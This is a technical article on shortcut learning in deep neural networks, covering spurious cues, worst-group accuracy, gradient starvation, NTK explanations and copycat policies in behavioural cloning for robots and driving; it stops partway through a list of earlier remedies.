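# Shortcut learning in deep networks and priming as a way to avoid it

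## What a shortcut is and why an ordinary test misses it

Shortcut learning is a common failure of deep neural networks. A network trained on labelled examples often learns to rely on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer, instead of the one its developers intended. The standard example is an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them. It does well on cows in a meadow but fails on a cow on a beach.

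*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many such failures under the name "shortcut learning". In one case, a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays performed well on scans from a number of hospitals but surprisingly poorly on scans from new ones. The model had learned to tell the hospitals apart, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the model could guess the diagnosis reasonably well from the hospital. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when an incidental pattern in that data changes.

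### Training and testing a network

A deep network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. For an image classifier, the input is the pixel values of a photograph and the output is a score for each possible label. A loss function turns each output into a number that is low when the right label gets a high score. The training program takes a small random batch of labelled examples, computes the loss, and calculates how quickly the loss would change as each parameter changes. These rates of change form the gradient. The program then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with another batch, often many thousands of times. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation, uses it to minimise the average error on the training set and includes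 no measure against shortcuts.

This procedure does not specify which part of the input the network should use. If grass helps to predict the label "cow", making the output depend on grass lowers the loss, just as making it depend on the animal's shape would. Which feature the network comes to rely on has much to do with how easily it can extract each one.

Low error on the training set is weak evidence that a network will do well on new examples, because a large network can memorise the ones it was trained on. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, a chapter of an online textbook, compares this to a student who learns the answers to past exams by heart and can't answer a new question. This is called overfitting. To guard against it, developers split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other. A random split gives both parts about the same make-up, so if 95% of the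 cows in the collection stand on grass, about 95% of the cows in the test set will too. Test data drawn the same way as the training data are called in-distribution, and test data drawn differently are called out-of-distribution. A good score on in-distribution data is evidence about more data of that kind, but the textbook warns that it supports no conclusion about out-of-distribution data without some assumption about how the two are related.

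So a random split is a good way to detect memorisation, but it can't show whether a model has learned to recognise cows or grass.

The cow example goes back to Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), but the evidence for it is thin, consisting of three photographs labelled by a commercial service. The service gave "cow" a confidence of 0.99 for the animal in a pasture, but did not include "cow" in its top five labels for either photograph of cows by the sea. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* tested classifiers more thoroughly on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. The classifier mislabelled 19.06% of new pictures from camera sites that had supplied training images, and 41.04% of pictures from unfamiliar sites in the same region. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered these error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at unfamiliar sites was still more than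 double. Background is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, and lighting also differs from site to site.

### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues built a toy example in which they knew every regularity. They trained a small network on images that each contained one white star or one white moon. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted stars from moons in new images with the same arrangement. When the researchers put the shapes in other positions, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify them by location.

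At least three rules would have passed the first test: go by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. *Shortcuts*, a plain-language retelling in The Gradient, stresses that location and shape were both valid solutions given the training data. Only a changed test set can separate such rules, and each change exposes only the rules it disrupts. Moving the shapes breaks the location rule. Randomising their size breaks the pixel count, but a network that relied on location would still pass. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network would have prevented the location shortcut, because it applies the same small filters at every position in the image.

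They arrange decision rules in four nested sets, from largest to smallest. The table gives an example from each set that is not in the next.

| Set of rules | Example | Training images | In-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All possible rules | "Star" whenever there is a white pixel | fails | fails | fails |
| Rules that solve the training data | A memorised list of the training images | works | fails | fails |
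| Rules that also solve the in-distribution test | Location | works | works | fails |
| The intended solution | Shape | works | works | works |

A model that overfits by memorising its training images fails on new ones, so an ordinary test exposes it. A model that relies on a shortcut passes that test because the test images contain the same regularity. More data of the same kind reduces the risk of memorisation, but it also adds more pictures of cows on grass. Geirhos and colleagues observe that even very large datasets usually contain many regularities that a model can use as shortcuts.

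### The formal definition

Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, put the same idea in terms of loss. Let P_in be the distribution that supplies the training data and P_out a different one that supplies the out-of-distribution test. Write L_in(θ) and L_out(θ) for the average loss, on each distribution, of a network with parameters θ. The intended solution, θ*, is the one with the lowest expected loss over both distributions together. A shortcut solution, θₛ, satisfies two conditions:

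L_in(θₛ) ≈ L_in(θ*)

L_out(θₛ) ≫ L_out(θ*)

The two solutions perform about equally well on the training distribution, but the shortcut performs far worse than the other solution on the shifted one. In the cow example, P_in consists of photographs in which cows mostly stand on grass, while P_out includes cows in other places, such as indoors. The definition sets no threshold for "far worse" and doesn't specify P_out, so a rule that is a shortcut for one choice of P_out may be harmless for another.

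A core feature is one the model is meant to use to solve the task, such as the animal's shape. A spurious cue, such as the grass, predicts the label in training but has no reliable link to it elsewhere. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, distinguish the two more precisely. The cue adds information about the label beyond what the core feature provides during training, but adds none once the model is in use. For example, when the animal is blurred, grass makes "cow" more likely in the training photographs, but not in photographs where cows and camels are equally likely to stand on grass.

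*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is in the data, from a shortcut, which is a model's reliance on that correlation. A dataset can contain a spurious correlation that a given model never uses. Such correlations have two main sources. Some exist in nature, as when water birds live near water. Others come from how the data was collected, as when a signature happens to appear mostly on pictures of one class.

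### Accuracy by group

An example is aligned when the spurious cue points to the right label, and conflicting when it points to a wrong one. A cow on grass is aligned, a cow on sand is conflicting. Averages hide the conflicting examples because there are so few of them. Here are invented results for a classifier that has to tell cows from camels:

| Group | Type | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
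| Cow on grass | aligned | 500 | 496 | 99% |
| Camel on sand | aligned | 440 | 436 | 99% |
| Camel on grass | conflicting | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| Cow on sand | conflicting | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| All | | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The average accuracy is 95%, but the worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and cue where the model does worst, is 10%. A rule that used only the background would score 94% on these images, so we can learn almost nothing from the average about whether the classifier can recognise a cow.

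Real cases are similar. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made a dataset called Waterbirds by combining photographs of birds with separate photographs of land and water. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) gives the training counts: 3,498 land birds on land, 1,057 water birds on water, 184 land birds on water and 56 water birds on land. The background therefore matches the bird in about 95% of the images. After ordinary training, a standard image network reached 97.3% average accuracy on in-distribution test data but only 60.0% on the worst group, where a coin toss would give 50%. On a dataset of celebrity faces, with hair colour as the label and gender as the cue, average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

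Those same networks classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly in every group, including the rare ones. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains how this can happen. The network first uses the cue to fit the aligned examples. Once their loss is low, they do little to move the network towards the core feature, and it overfits to the few conflicting examples that remain. A result from Sagawa and colleagues fits this account. When they stopped ordinary training on Waterbirds early, average test accuracy was still 93.8%, but accuracy on the worst group was 7.1% on the training images and 6.7% on the test images. Perfect training accuracy on conflicting examples therefore does not show that a network has learned the core feature.

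When there are only two labels, every mistake on a conflicting example matches the cue, but with more options a model can make mistakes that don't. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a study of robots that act on language instructions, therefore distinguishes mistakes that follow the cue from other mistakes. Its out-of-distribution test swaps the pairings of task and visual cue found in training. The "shortcut rate" is the percentage of these trials in which the robot attempts the task that the cue points to instead of the one in the instruction.

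### Does "shortcut" depend on what someone intended?

All of this assumes that somebody knows which features are core. Geirhos and colleagues grant that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 machine-learning papers and found that only 12 used the statistical definition, in which a correlation is spurious when it is not causal. In 126 papers a correlation was considered spurious because it would not generalise to unseen data, in 104 because it was irrelevant to the task, in 80 because it was harmful, and in 53 because a human would not use it. Some papers gave several of these reasons. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) likewise finds no unified formal definition in the field.

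Context is also often good evidence, so it is not obvious why a classifier should be faulted for associating cows with grass. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. Neither causes the other, but both follow the phase of the moon, so a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night might do fairly well. People also use background when they recognise objects, and Wen and colleagues deliberately leave it available to their network.

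Relying on grass to recognize cows is not a problem if a model will only ever see cows on grass. Nothing in a photograph itself makes grass a spurious cue. A developer can specify where the model will be used and ask which relations in the training data will hold there, without settling what is essential to a cow. Bell and Wang quote a version of this criterion from earlier work on invariant learning, in which a correlation is spurious if one does not expect it to hold in future data as it did in past data.

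*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) illustrates the criterion with numbers. The model has one core feature and one cue, each of which matches a two-valued label some of the time. Let γ be the correlation of the core feature with the label, and let ρ_train and ρ_test be the correlations of the cue with the label in training and in use. A simple linear classifier switches to following the cue once ρ_train exceeds γ. Following the cue instead of the core feature changes its error in use by (γ − ρ_test)/2. Li sets γ at 0.55 and ρ_train at 0.80, so in training the core feature matches the label 77.5% of the time and the cue 90% of the time. If ρ_test is 0.70, the classifier's error is 15%, lower than the 22.5% it would get by following the core feature. If the same classifier is used where ρ_test is −0.30, its error is 65%, which is worse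 than chance.

Sometimes we can prove that a model relies on a shortcut without considering what anyone intended it to learn. Tanaka and colleagues studied models that predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a given problem. Both algorithms use only the order of candidate solutions' scores, so stretching the scale without changing the order cannot affect how they search. A prediction model given the full set of features scored an R² of 0.85 on the original problems (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average) and 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model restricted to features that stretching does not change scored 0.45 on both. The right answers had not changed, so the first model's score dropped because it relied on information that the algorithms do not use.

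For most tasks there is no such proof, so applying the criterion requires a forecast. Bell and Wang complain, fairly, that researchers rarely specify the data to which a model should generalise, and that the same cue may be judged differently depending on whether the test pictures come from another city or another continent. A classifier can use grass as evidence if its camera is fixed over one pasture, but one that relies on grass in a phone app for travellers has learned a shortcut.

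The criterion does not cover every kind of harm. Online abuse does target minority groups, so mentions of those groups consistently predict abusive text. A filter that relies on them will penalise innocent mentions for as long as the correlation lasts. A stable correlation does not make this harm acceptable, and measuring accuracy separately on innocent mentions would reveal it.

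## Predicting which cue a network will learn

Training data usually contains several features that predict the label, and a network may rely on a less reliable one. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains this by a feature's predictivity, which is how well it predicts the label, and its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. A developer has to estimate both to guess which cue a network will learn.

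### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues built artificial datasets in which they could separately set how well a feature predicts the label and how available it is to the network. Each example started as two numbers, one for the core feature and one for the cue. The sign of the core number matched the label in 90% of examples, and the sign of the cue number did so in 90% or fewer. The researchers then spread the two numbers over 100 input values. They made a feature more available by multiplying its number by a larger factor before this step, and less available by passing it through random nonlinear layers, which a network has to undo before it can use the feature.

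The best possible classifier for such data may also use the cue, so the researchers defined a network's shortcut bias as how much more it relied on the cue than that classifier did. When both features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the cue was available enough, they relied on it even though the core feature was more predictive. In a test with a cue that was 85% predictive and 64 times as strong as the core feature, deeper networks had a larger bias. Networks with nonlinear units also had a larger bias than linear ones.

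The same thing happened with pictures. The researchers drew a circle and a square whose colours stood for the two features, and trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. The network favoured the larger shape even when that shape was less predictive. On Waterbirds, accuracy on conflicting images rose when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or took out the background's colour. Backgrounds fill much of a photograph, which helps explain why they so often become shortcuts.

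### A worked example

A small calculation shows how availability can outweigh predictivity. Each label is +1 or −1, and the core feature always equals the label. The cue is +3 or −3, and its sign matches the label in 95% of examples. The model computes a score, which is a weighted sum of the two features, and predicts the score's sign. Its loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−label × score)).

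Each example pushes the weights in the direction of label × input, with a strength of 1/(1 + exp(label × score)). When both weights are zero, every score is zero, so every example has strength 0.5. The average of label × core feature is 1, and the average of label × cue is 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 2.7. One gradient step of size 1 therefore gives a core weight of 0.5 and a cue weight of 1.35.

In a conflicting example with label +1, the core feature is +1 and the cue is −3. The example's score is 0.5 − 4.05 = −3.55, so the model misclassifies it. The table continues the calculation, using all the data at every step.

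| Step | Core weight | Cue weight | Score, aligned example | Score, conflicting example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.35 | 4.55 | −3.55 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.23 | 4.26 | −3.14 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.76 | 3.38 | −1.17 |
| 23 | 1.87 | 0.61 | 3.71 | 0.03 |

The model needs 22 more steps to undo the effect of the first. After step 1, the strength of each aligned example drops from 0.5 to about 0.01, because the model already classifies it correctly by a wide margin. The model could also have learned the core feature from these examples, but now they hardly change the weights. Each conflicting example has a strength of 0.97, but only one example in twenty is conflicting. The core weight grows by only 0.06 in the second step, compared with 0.5 in the first.

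The repair is even slower when conflicting examples are rarer. The second step raises their score by 0.41 when they make up 5% of the examples, but by only 0.04 when they make up 1%. If the cue always agrees with the label, no repair happens. Every example then pushes the core and cue weights in the ratio 1 to 3, so the cue weight stays three times the core weight. A conflicting example seen later would score −8 times the core weight, and further training would only make the model more confident in the wrong answer.

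The example also gives a rough rule for the start of training. After one step from zero, a feature of size s that agrees with the label with probability p contributes s²(2p − 1)/2 to the score. The core feature contributes 0.5 and the cue 4.05. Because the contribution grows with the square of the size, a cue of size 3 would outweigh the perfect core feature after one step even if it agreed with the label only 56% of the time.

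### Simplicity bias

Besides size, the complexity of the rule that a feature requires also affects its availability. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They defined a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to make the best use of the feature. If all positive examples lie on one side of a point and all negative ones on the other, one piece is enough. If positive and negative examples alternate in seven bands, or "slabs", the boundary needs six.

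Shuffling one feature's values among the test examples shows whether a trained network used that feature. Accuracy falls to 50% if the network depended on the feature and stays the same if the network ignored it. In one experiment, networks were given a single one-piece feature and 249 complex ones, each sufficient to predict the label perfectly, and they used only the one-piece feature. In another, each picture joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, and a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

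Networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less predictive. In another dataset, the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of the seven-slab features could give 100%. Small networks trained on all the features scored about 95% on test data, and shuffling the simple feature reduced this to 50%. Networks of the same sizes scored 100% when trained without the simple feature, so they were able to learn the complex ones. A search over learning rate, batch size and two other settings did not change the outcome.

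Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer and two perfectly predictive features. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later defined the bias more generally for such networks.

Simplicity helps predict which feature a network will learn when one needs a much more complicated rule than the other. It can't explain the worked example, where each feature needs only a single straight boundary and the network learns the cue faster because it is larger. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also argues that simplicity bias describes early training and doesn't explain why the network fails to learn the more predictive feature later.

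### Gradient starvation

A network may fail to learn a second feature because learning the first removes the signal it would use to learn the second. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) found that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones and named this effect gradient starvation. The same effect occurs in the worked example as the aligned examples contribute less to the gradient.

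Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, defined it formally. Let s₁ be the strength of feature 1 in the training data, and z₂ the trained network's response to feature 2. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0

In words, making the first feature stronger leaves the trained network less responsive to the second. They proved this for a simplified model of a very wide network when two features of unequal strength overlap in the same examples. Their proof uses cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, which for two labels is the logistic loss of the worked example. They illustrate the idea with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can fit the whole book by following the arrows, and then it has no error left from which to learn chess.

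If this account is right, keeping the scores small enough for the aligned examples to retain their influence should help. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty on the square of the network's output. They used handwritten digits whose colour agreed with the label 80% to 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the penalty. A network trained on grey digits, which had no colour to use, reached 73.0%. On the celebrity faces, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.35% to 83.24%.

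The digit result probably overstates the gain, because the researchers chose the training settings using the test data. It does show how the penalty worked. On coloured images with the digit removed, the penalised network scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary one, so it had still learned the colour. But it was less confident about the colour and had also learned the shapes, which outweighed the colour when both were present.

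### Cross-entropy and memorised exceptions

Starvation slows learning, but the model in the worked example would recover and come to depend almost entirely on the core feature if trained for long enough. Puli and colleagues showed that this recovery can fail when the input also contains noise.

Their setup is close to the worked example. The core feature always equals the label, and the cue has size 10 and agrees with the label 90% of the time. They added 298 noise inputs and trained a linear model on 1,000 examples. After 50,000 passes through the data, the model classified every training example correctly. On test data in which the cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time, it scored below 40%, worse than guessing. Accuracy was about 90% on aligned test examples and about 30% on conflicting ones.

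The model had used the cue for the aligned examples and memorised the roughly 100 conflicting ones. Each example has its own noise pattern, so small weights on many noise inputs are enough to correct the conflicting examples. With d inputs, these weights raise the scores of the memorised examples in proportion to d, but disturb the scores of other examples only in proportion to √d. The corrections don't carry over to new conflicting examples, because their noise is different.

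Cross-entropy favours this solution because the loss never quite reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the margins (label × score). When some straight boundary separates the classes perfectly, the weights approach the max-margin solution, which gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible weights. The cue is ten times as large as the core feature, so using it takes much smaller weights. Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin solution depends more on the cue than on the core feature if exceptions are rare enough and both the cue and the number of inputs are large enough. This can happen even when the model has fewer parameters than training examples. Puli and colleagues also point out that an earlier proof assumed inputs without noise when it showed that ordinary training ends up with the core feature alone.

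This account is consistent with the results of Sagawa and colleagues, whose Waterbirds networks fitted the rare training images but failed on similar test images. It also offers a second explanation for why the output penalty works, because the penalty makes margins more equal across examples. Puli and colleagues showed that the penalty works in their linear task even though an assumption of the starvation proof does not hold there. The penalty's success is therefore weak evidence for one explanation over the other, and both may contribute.

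### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions of the neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) makes the idea of availability more exact. It measures how far training on one example changes a network's output on another. For inputs x and x′ it is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here f(x) is the network's output, and ∇f(x) lists how fast that output changes with each parameter. If K(x, x′) is large, a training step that raises the output for x′ also raises it for x. In an extremely wide network, the kernel K stays almost constant during training, so its initial values determine what the network will learn quickly.

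An eigenfunction of the kernel is a pattern of outputs across the data that the kernel only rescales, by a factor λ called the eigenvalue. If the loss is the squared error, the part of the error that follows this pattern shrinks with time t as exp(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate. The network therefore learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

For a linear model, the kernel is the dot product of the two inputs. In the worked example, its eigenvalues are 9.83 and 0.17. The first eigenfunction is mostly the cue, with a weight of 0.96 on the cue and 0.29 on the core feature. The second is close to zero on aligned examples and large on conflicting ones. The model has to learn the second eigenfunction to get the conflicting examples right, but under squared error it would do so about 56 times more slowly than it learns the first.

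Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, proved a general result of this kind for linear networks. They assumed that the data falls into clusters, such as water birds on water and water birds on land, and that most examples are in the clusters where the shortcut matches the label, as it does for water birds on water. If the clusters' centres are at similar distances from zero, directions that point towards the bigger clusters have larger eigenvalues. The network learns directions with larger eigenvalues faster, so it learns the shortcut first.

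They also worked out how much influence each direction keeps after training with squared error. Suppose the clusters' centres lie at right angles to one another. Let π be a cluster's share of the data, m the distance of its centre from zero, and V the average variance within clusters. The weight on that cluster's direction has the size

πm / (V + πm²)

When m = 1 and V = 0.1, a cluster with 47.5% of the data gets a weight of 0.83, and one with 2.5% gets 0.20. If V were zero, both would get 1. The shortcut's lasting influence therefore comes from both the spread of examples within each cluster and the imbalance between clusters.

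Hermann and colleagues had earlier used the same kernel and concluded that linear networks have no availability bias, while networks with ReLU units do. (A ReLU unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise.) Under their theorem, a ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of strength and separation between the classes. By that rule, the network becomes more sensitive to a cue that is 85% predictive than to a core feature that is 90% predictive once the cue is about 1.24 times as strong. The proof gives only the direction of the bias because the difference first appears in a ninth derivative. It also assumes very small variance, and Lim and colleagues point out that this assumption hides the effect they found in linear networks.

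Lim and colleagues also dispute that large margins are the whole cause. They proved that as the output penalty becomes very strong, a linear network approaches the squared-error solution, which still favours the shortcut.

Their evidence from real images is weaker than their proofs. They measured availability by how closely a labelling of the images matches the kernel's top eigenfunctions. They based the shortcut labelling for Waterbirds on the test predictions of a trained network, which mostly answered "water bird" only for water birds on water. Because the labelling came from these predictions, it is unsurprising that they matched it slightly better than the true labels, at about 83% against 82%. The availability of the shortcut labelling was higher than that of the true labels by 0.0153 ± 0.045 with cross-entropy, which is indistinguishable from zero, and by a clearer 0.0182 ± 0.0079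 with squared error.

The cue a network learns first is not always the one its final predictions follow. In one of their experiments, they shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40%, trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, and also tested a labelling based on the background alone. Early in training, the network learned this labelling more slowly than the true labels, and its measured availability was lower throughout. The final predictions were still closer to the background labelling than to the true labels.

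Lim and colleagues attribute this to a second shortcut. More than three quarters of the training images show land birds, so the network began by answering "land bird" every time. That answer matches the true labels more often than it matches the background labels, so the network appeared to learn the true labels faster. An early measurement can therefore miss a shortcut that develops later, which matters for remedies that assume a network learns its shortcuts first.

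### A proof for the XOR problem

The kernel analysis treats a network as nearly linear in its parameters. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) does not make this simplification. It analyses a small network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, where stochastic gradient descent trains both layers together on the logistic loss, with new examples at every step.

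Each input is a list of d values, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are the same, which is the exclusive-or function (XOR). Neither value alone predicts the label, so the network has to combine them. The third value is the cue, and it agrees with the label except in a fraction λ of examples (λ is not an eigenvalue here). The other values are noise.

The proof follows the weights through training:

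1. In a very short opening phase, the sign of each hidden unit's cue weight comes to match the sign of its output weight. After that, each step strengthens the cue.
2. The cue weights grow exponentially. The XOR weights also grow, but the cue gets a head start that increases with √d. By the end of this phase, the network answers from the cue alone on almost all inputs.
3. The network now classifies aligned examples with large margins, so their gradients shrink. The cue grows more slowly, and the growth of the XOR weights almost stops.

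The theorem applies when exceptions become vanishingly rare as d grows, with λ much smaller than 1/log d. Accuracy then approaches 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting ones, even with enough data to learn XOR if the cue were absent. In one version of the theorem, the network still fails with far more data than that.

If the share of exceptions stays constant, the outlook is better. The cue's weight stops growing when the pull of the conflicting examples balances that of the aligned ones. In a simplified model of a single hidden unit, the XOR weight then grows at the rate

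R = 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ)

This is 0.28 when 5% of examples conflict, 0.09 when 1% do and 0.014 when 0.1% do. The repair continues but becomes much slower, as in the worked example. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations are consistent with this. With enough conflicting examples, some hidden units learned XOR after several hundred steps while others kept the cue, so the network learned the right rule without losing the shortcut.

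### A shortcut one pixel wide

In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) planted a cue in real photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. For each class, they chose one pixel position and one colour, and set that pixel to that colour in every training picture of the class. People can hardly see the change.

A ResNet-18 scored 94.01% on unmodified test pictures when trained on the original pictures, but only 15.56% when trained on the altered ones. Guessing would give 10%. The network trained on altered pictures still reached nearly 100% on its training data within a few passes. When the researchers moved the planted pixels onto different pictures, the network's answer followed the pixel 72.43% of the time. Two vision transformers, which process images differently from convolutional networks such as ResNet-18, fell from 87% and 89% to about 18%.

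The pixel agrees with the label in every training picture, which is the case where the network in the worked example never recovers. The result also shows that area alone is a poor measure of availability. Lim and colleagues found that a larger planted patch was more available than a smaller one, but one pixel can be enough if it always has the same extreme colour in the same place. Wu and colleagues chose the pixel by searching for the position and colour that differed most, and most consistently, from the original pictures.

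A change to the training data helps only if it disrupts the particular cue, here the pixel. Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training picture, raised accuracy on clean pictures to 61.68%. Adding RandAugment, which applies random changes such as shifts in colour, raised it to 79.70%. Adversarial training, which adds small worst-case changes across the whole picture, left accuracy at 11.08%.

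### Larger models, more data and pretraining

Larger networks did no better in these experiments. Wu and colleagues trained six versions of one network on the one-pixel data, from 0.37 million to 146 million parameters. The smallest scored 21.20% on clean pictures and the largest 18.04%, with no steady trend between them. On Hermann and colleagues' artificial data, extra depth made the bias worse. These networks are small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about the largest models now in use.

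More data helps if it includes enough examples in which the shortcut conflicts with the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem shows that more data alone may not be enough when such examples are vanishingly rare. Their simulations suggest that a steady supply of these examples eventually lets the network learn the core feature.

The effect of pretraining, or first training a network on a large general dataset, depends on what the network has already learned. Lim and colleagues tested this with pictures of dogs and cats in which 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch relied on the shortcut, darkness. Pretraining on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that includes many dogs and cats, made the core feature, the kind of animal, more available than the shortcut, and the network relied mostly on it. Wen and colleagues' priming technique also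 aims to make the core feature easier to use, but does so through an extra input.

Pretraining on the same collection was not enough to prevent shortcuts on Waterbirds or the celebrity faces. The pretrained network recognised 93% of water birds on water but only 47% of those on land, and it classified only 40% of blond men as blond. Pretraining did not help against the planted pixel either. Wu and colleagues trained a network on the clean CIFAR-10 pictures and then on the altered ones, and it still learned the shortcut.

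## Robot and driving policies that copy the previous action

Wen and colleagues arrived at priming after several years of work on a shortcut in robots and self-driving cars. The controller of such a machine, known as a policy, takes in observations such as camera images and puts out actions such as steering and braking. Behavioral cloning trains a policy by supervised learning to reproduce an expert's actions, for example those of a human driver. The training data is a recording of what the expert saw and did at each moment, and training minimises the average of

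(π(oₜ₋ₖ, …, oₜ) − aₜ)²

π is the policy, oₜ and aₜ are the observation and the expert's action at time t, and k is the number of past observations the policy receives. Once trained, the policy drives alone, so its own actions affect its later observations.

### Why past frames help and harm

A single camera frame does not show how fast other cars are moving. It also does not show the car's own speed, though a separate input can supply that. A pedestrian now hidden behind a parked car may have been visible a second ago. Many policies therefore receive several recent frames.

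Those frames also reveal the previous action, because comparing the last two shows whether the car is standing still or speeding up. Experts act smoothly, so their next action is nearly always the same as the previous one.

A policy that learns the copycat shortcut repeats the previous action instead of responding to the scene. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. If the recording has 100 frames and the driver switches from braking to accelerating once, a policy that always repeats the driver's previous action gets 99 frames right. On the road there is no driver to copy, so the policy repeats its own last action, which was to brake, and the car never moves again. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*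 (Codevilla, 2019) had already reported cars that stay stopped, which is known as the inertia problem.

The previous action is a shortcut for a driving policy, as grass is for a classifier that recognizes cows. The frame in which the light turns green is a conflicting example, because the previous action was to stay stopped and the correct action is to go. Mistakes are a bigger problem here than in image classification because they affect what the policy sees next. If it misses a green light, it sees more frames of a stationary car at a green light, and the expert's recordings contain hardly any of these.

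### Lower error and worse driving

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, described a broader problem, causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. Their example is a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that can see the dashboard reaches a low training error by braking whenever the light is on, but it then has no reason to start braking. If the developer covers the dashboard, the policy has to use the view of the road.

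The typical symptom is that extra information improves predictions on held-out demonstrations but makes the driving worse. De Haan and colleagues cite results by Wang and colleagues, who trained two policies with the same architecture to drive in a realistic video game and gave only one of them the car's past positions.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Validation perplexity (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
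| Distance (higher is better) | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Overfitting would have made the validation score worse, but copying improves it, because the expert's actions are just as smooth in the held-out demonstrations.

Wen and colleagues (2020) checked for copying more directly. They let cloned policies control six simulated robots, then trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. On every robot, the policies' actions were easier to predict than the expert's. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the prediction error was about an eighth of the expert's. Policies with more predictable actions also tended to earn less reward. One walking robot fell over because its right knee stayed extended, and some policies for a cheetah-like robot never started to move.

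On five of the six robots, a policy that saw two frames still did better than one that saw a single frame, but much worse than the expert. An improvement from adding history therefore does not prove that a policy has avoided the shortcut.

### When copying fits the data best

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, worked out roughly when training will favour copying. Let ε be the fraction of frames in which copying the previous action fails, and assume for simplicity that each failure has a squared error of 1. Copying then has an average loss of ε. The policy that would drive best also has some loss, E, because demonstrations are noisy and no network fits them perfectly. Training favours copying if

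E > ε

If the expert changes action in 1% of frames (ε = 0.01), copying the previous action has a loss of 0.01 and beats a good driving policy with a loss of 0.02 (E = 0.02). The shortcut becomes more likely when the expert is smoother, which lowers ε, or when the demonstrations are noisier or the images more complicated, which raises E. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is incomplete, because some other policy might both drive better and fit the data better than copying does.

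### Earlier remedies and what they cost

de Haan and colleagues tried to discover which inputs the expert responds to. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the input into n separate factors. Each is either a cause of the expert's action or not, which gives 2ⁿ possible sets of causes.
2. Train one network for all the sets by masking a random selection of factors in each example and telling the network which ones are masked.
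3. Test different masks, either by running the policy and recording its total reward or by asking the expert what to do in states where the masked policies disagree most.
4. Estimate from the results how much each factor helps, and keep the best mask.

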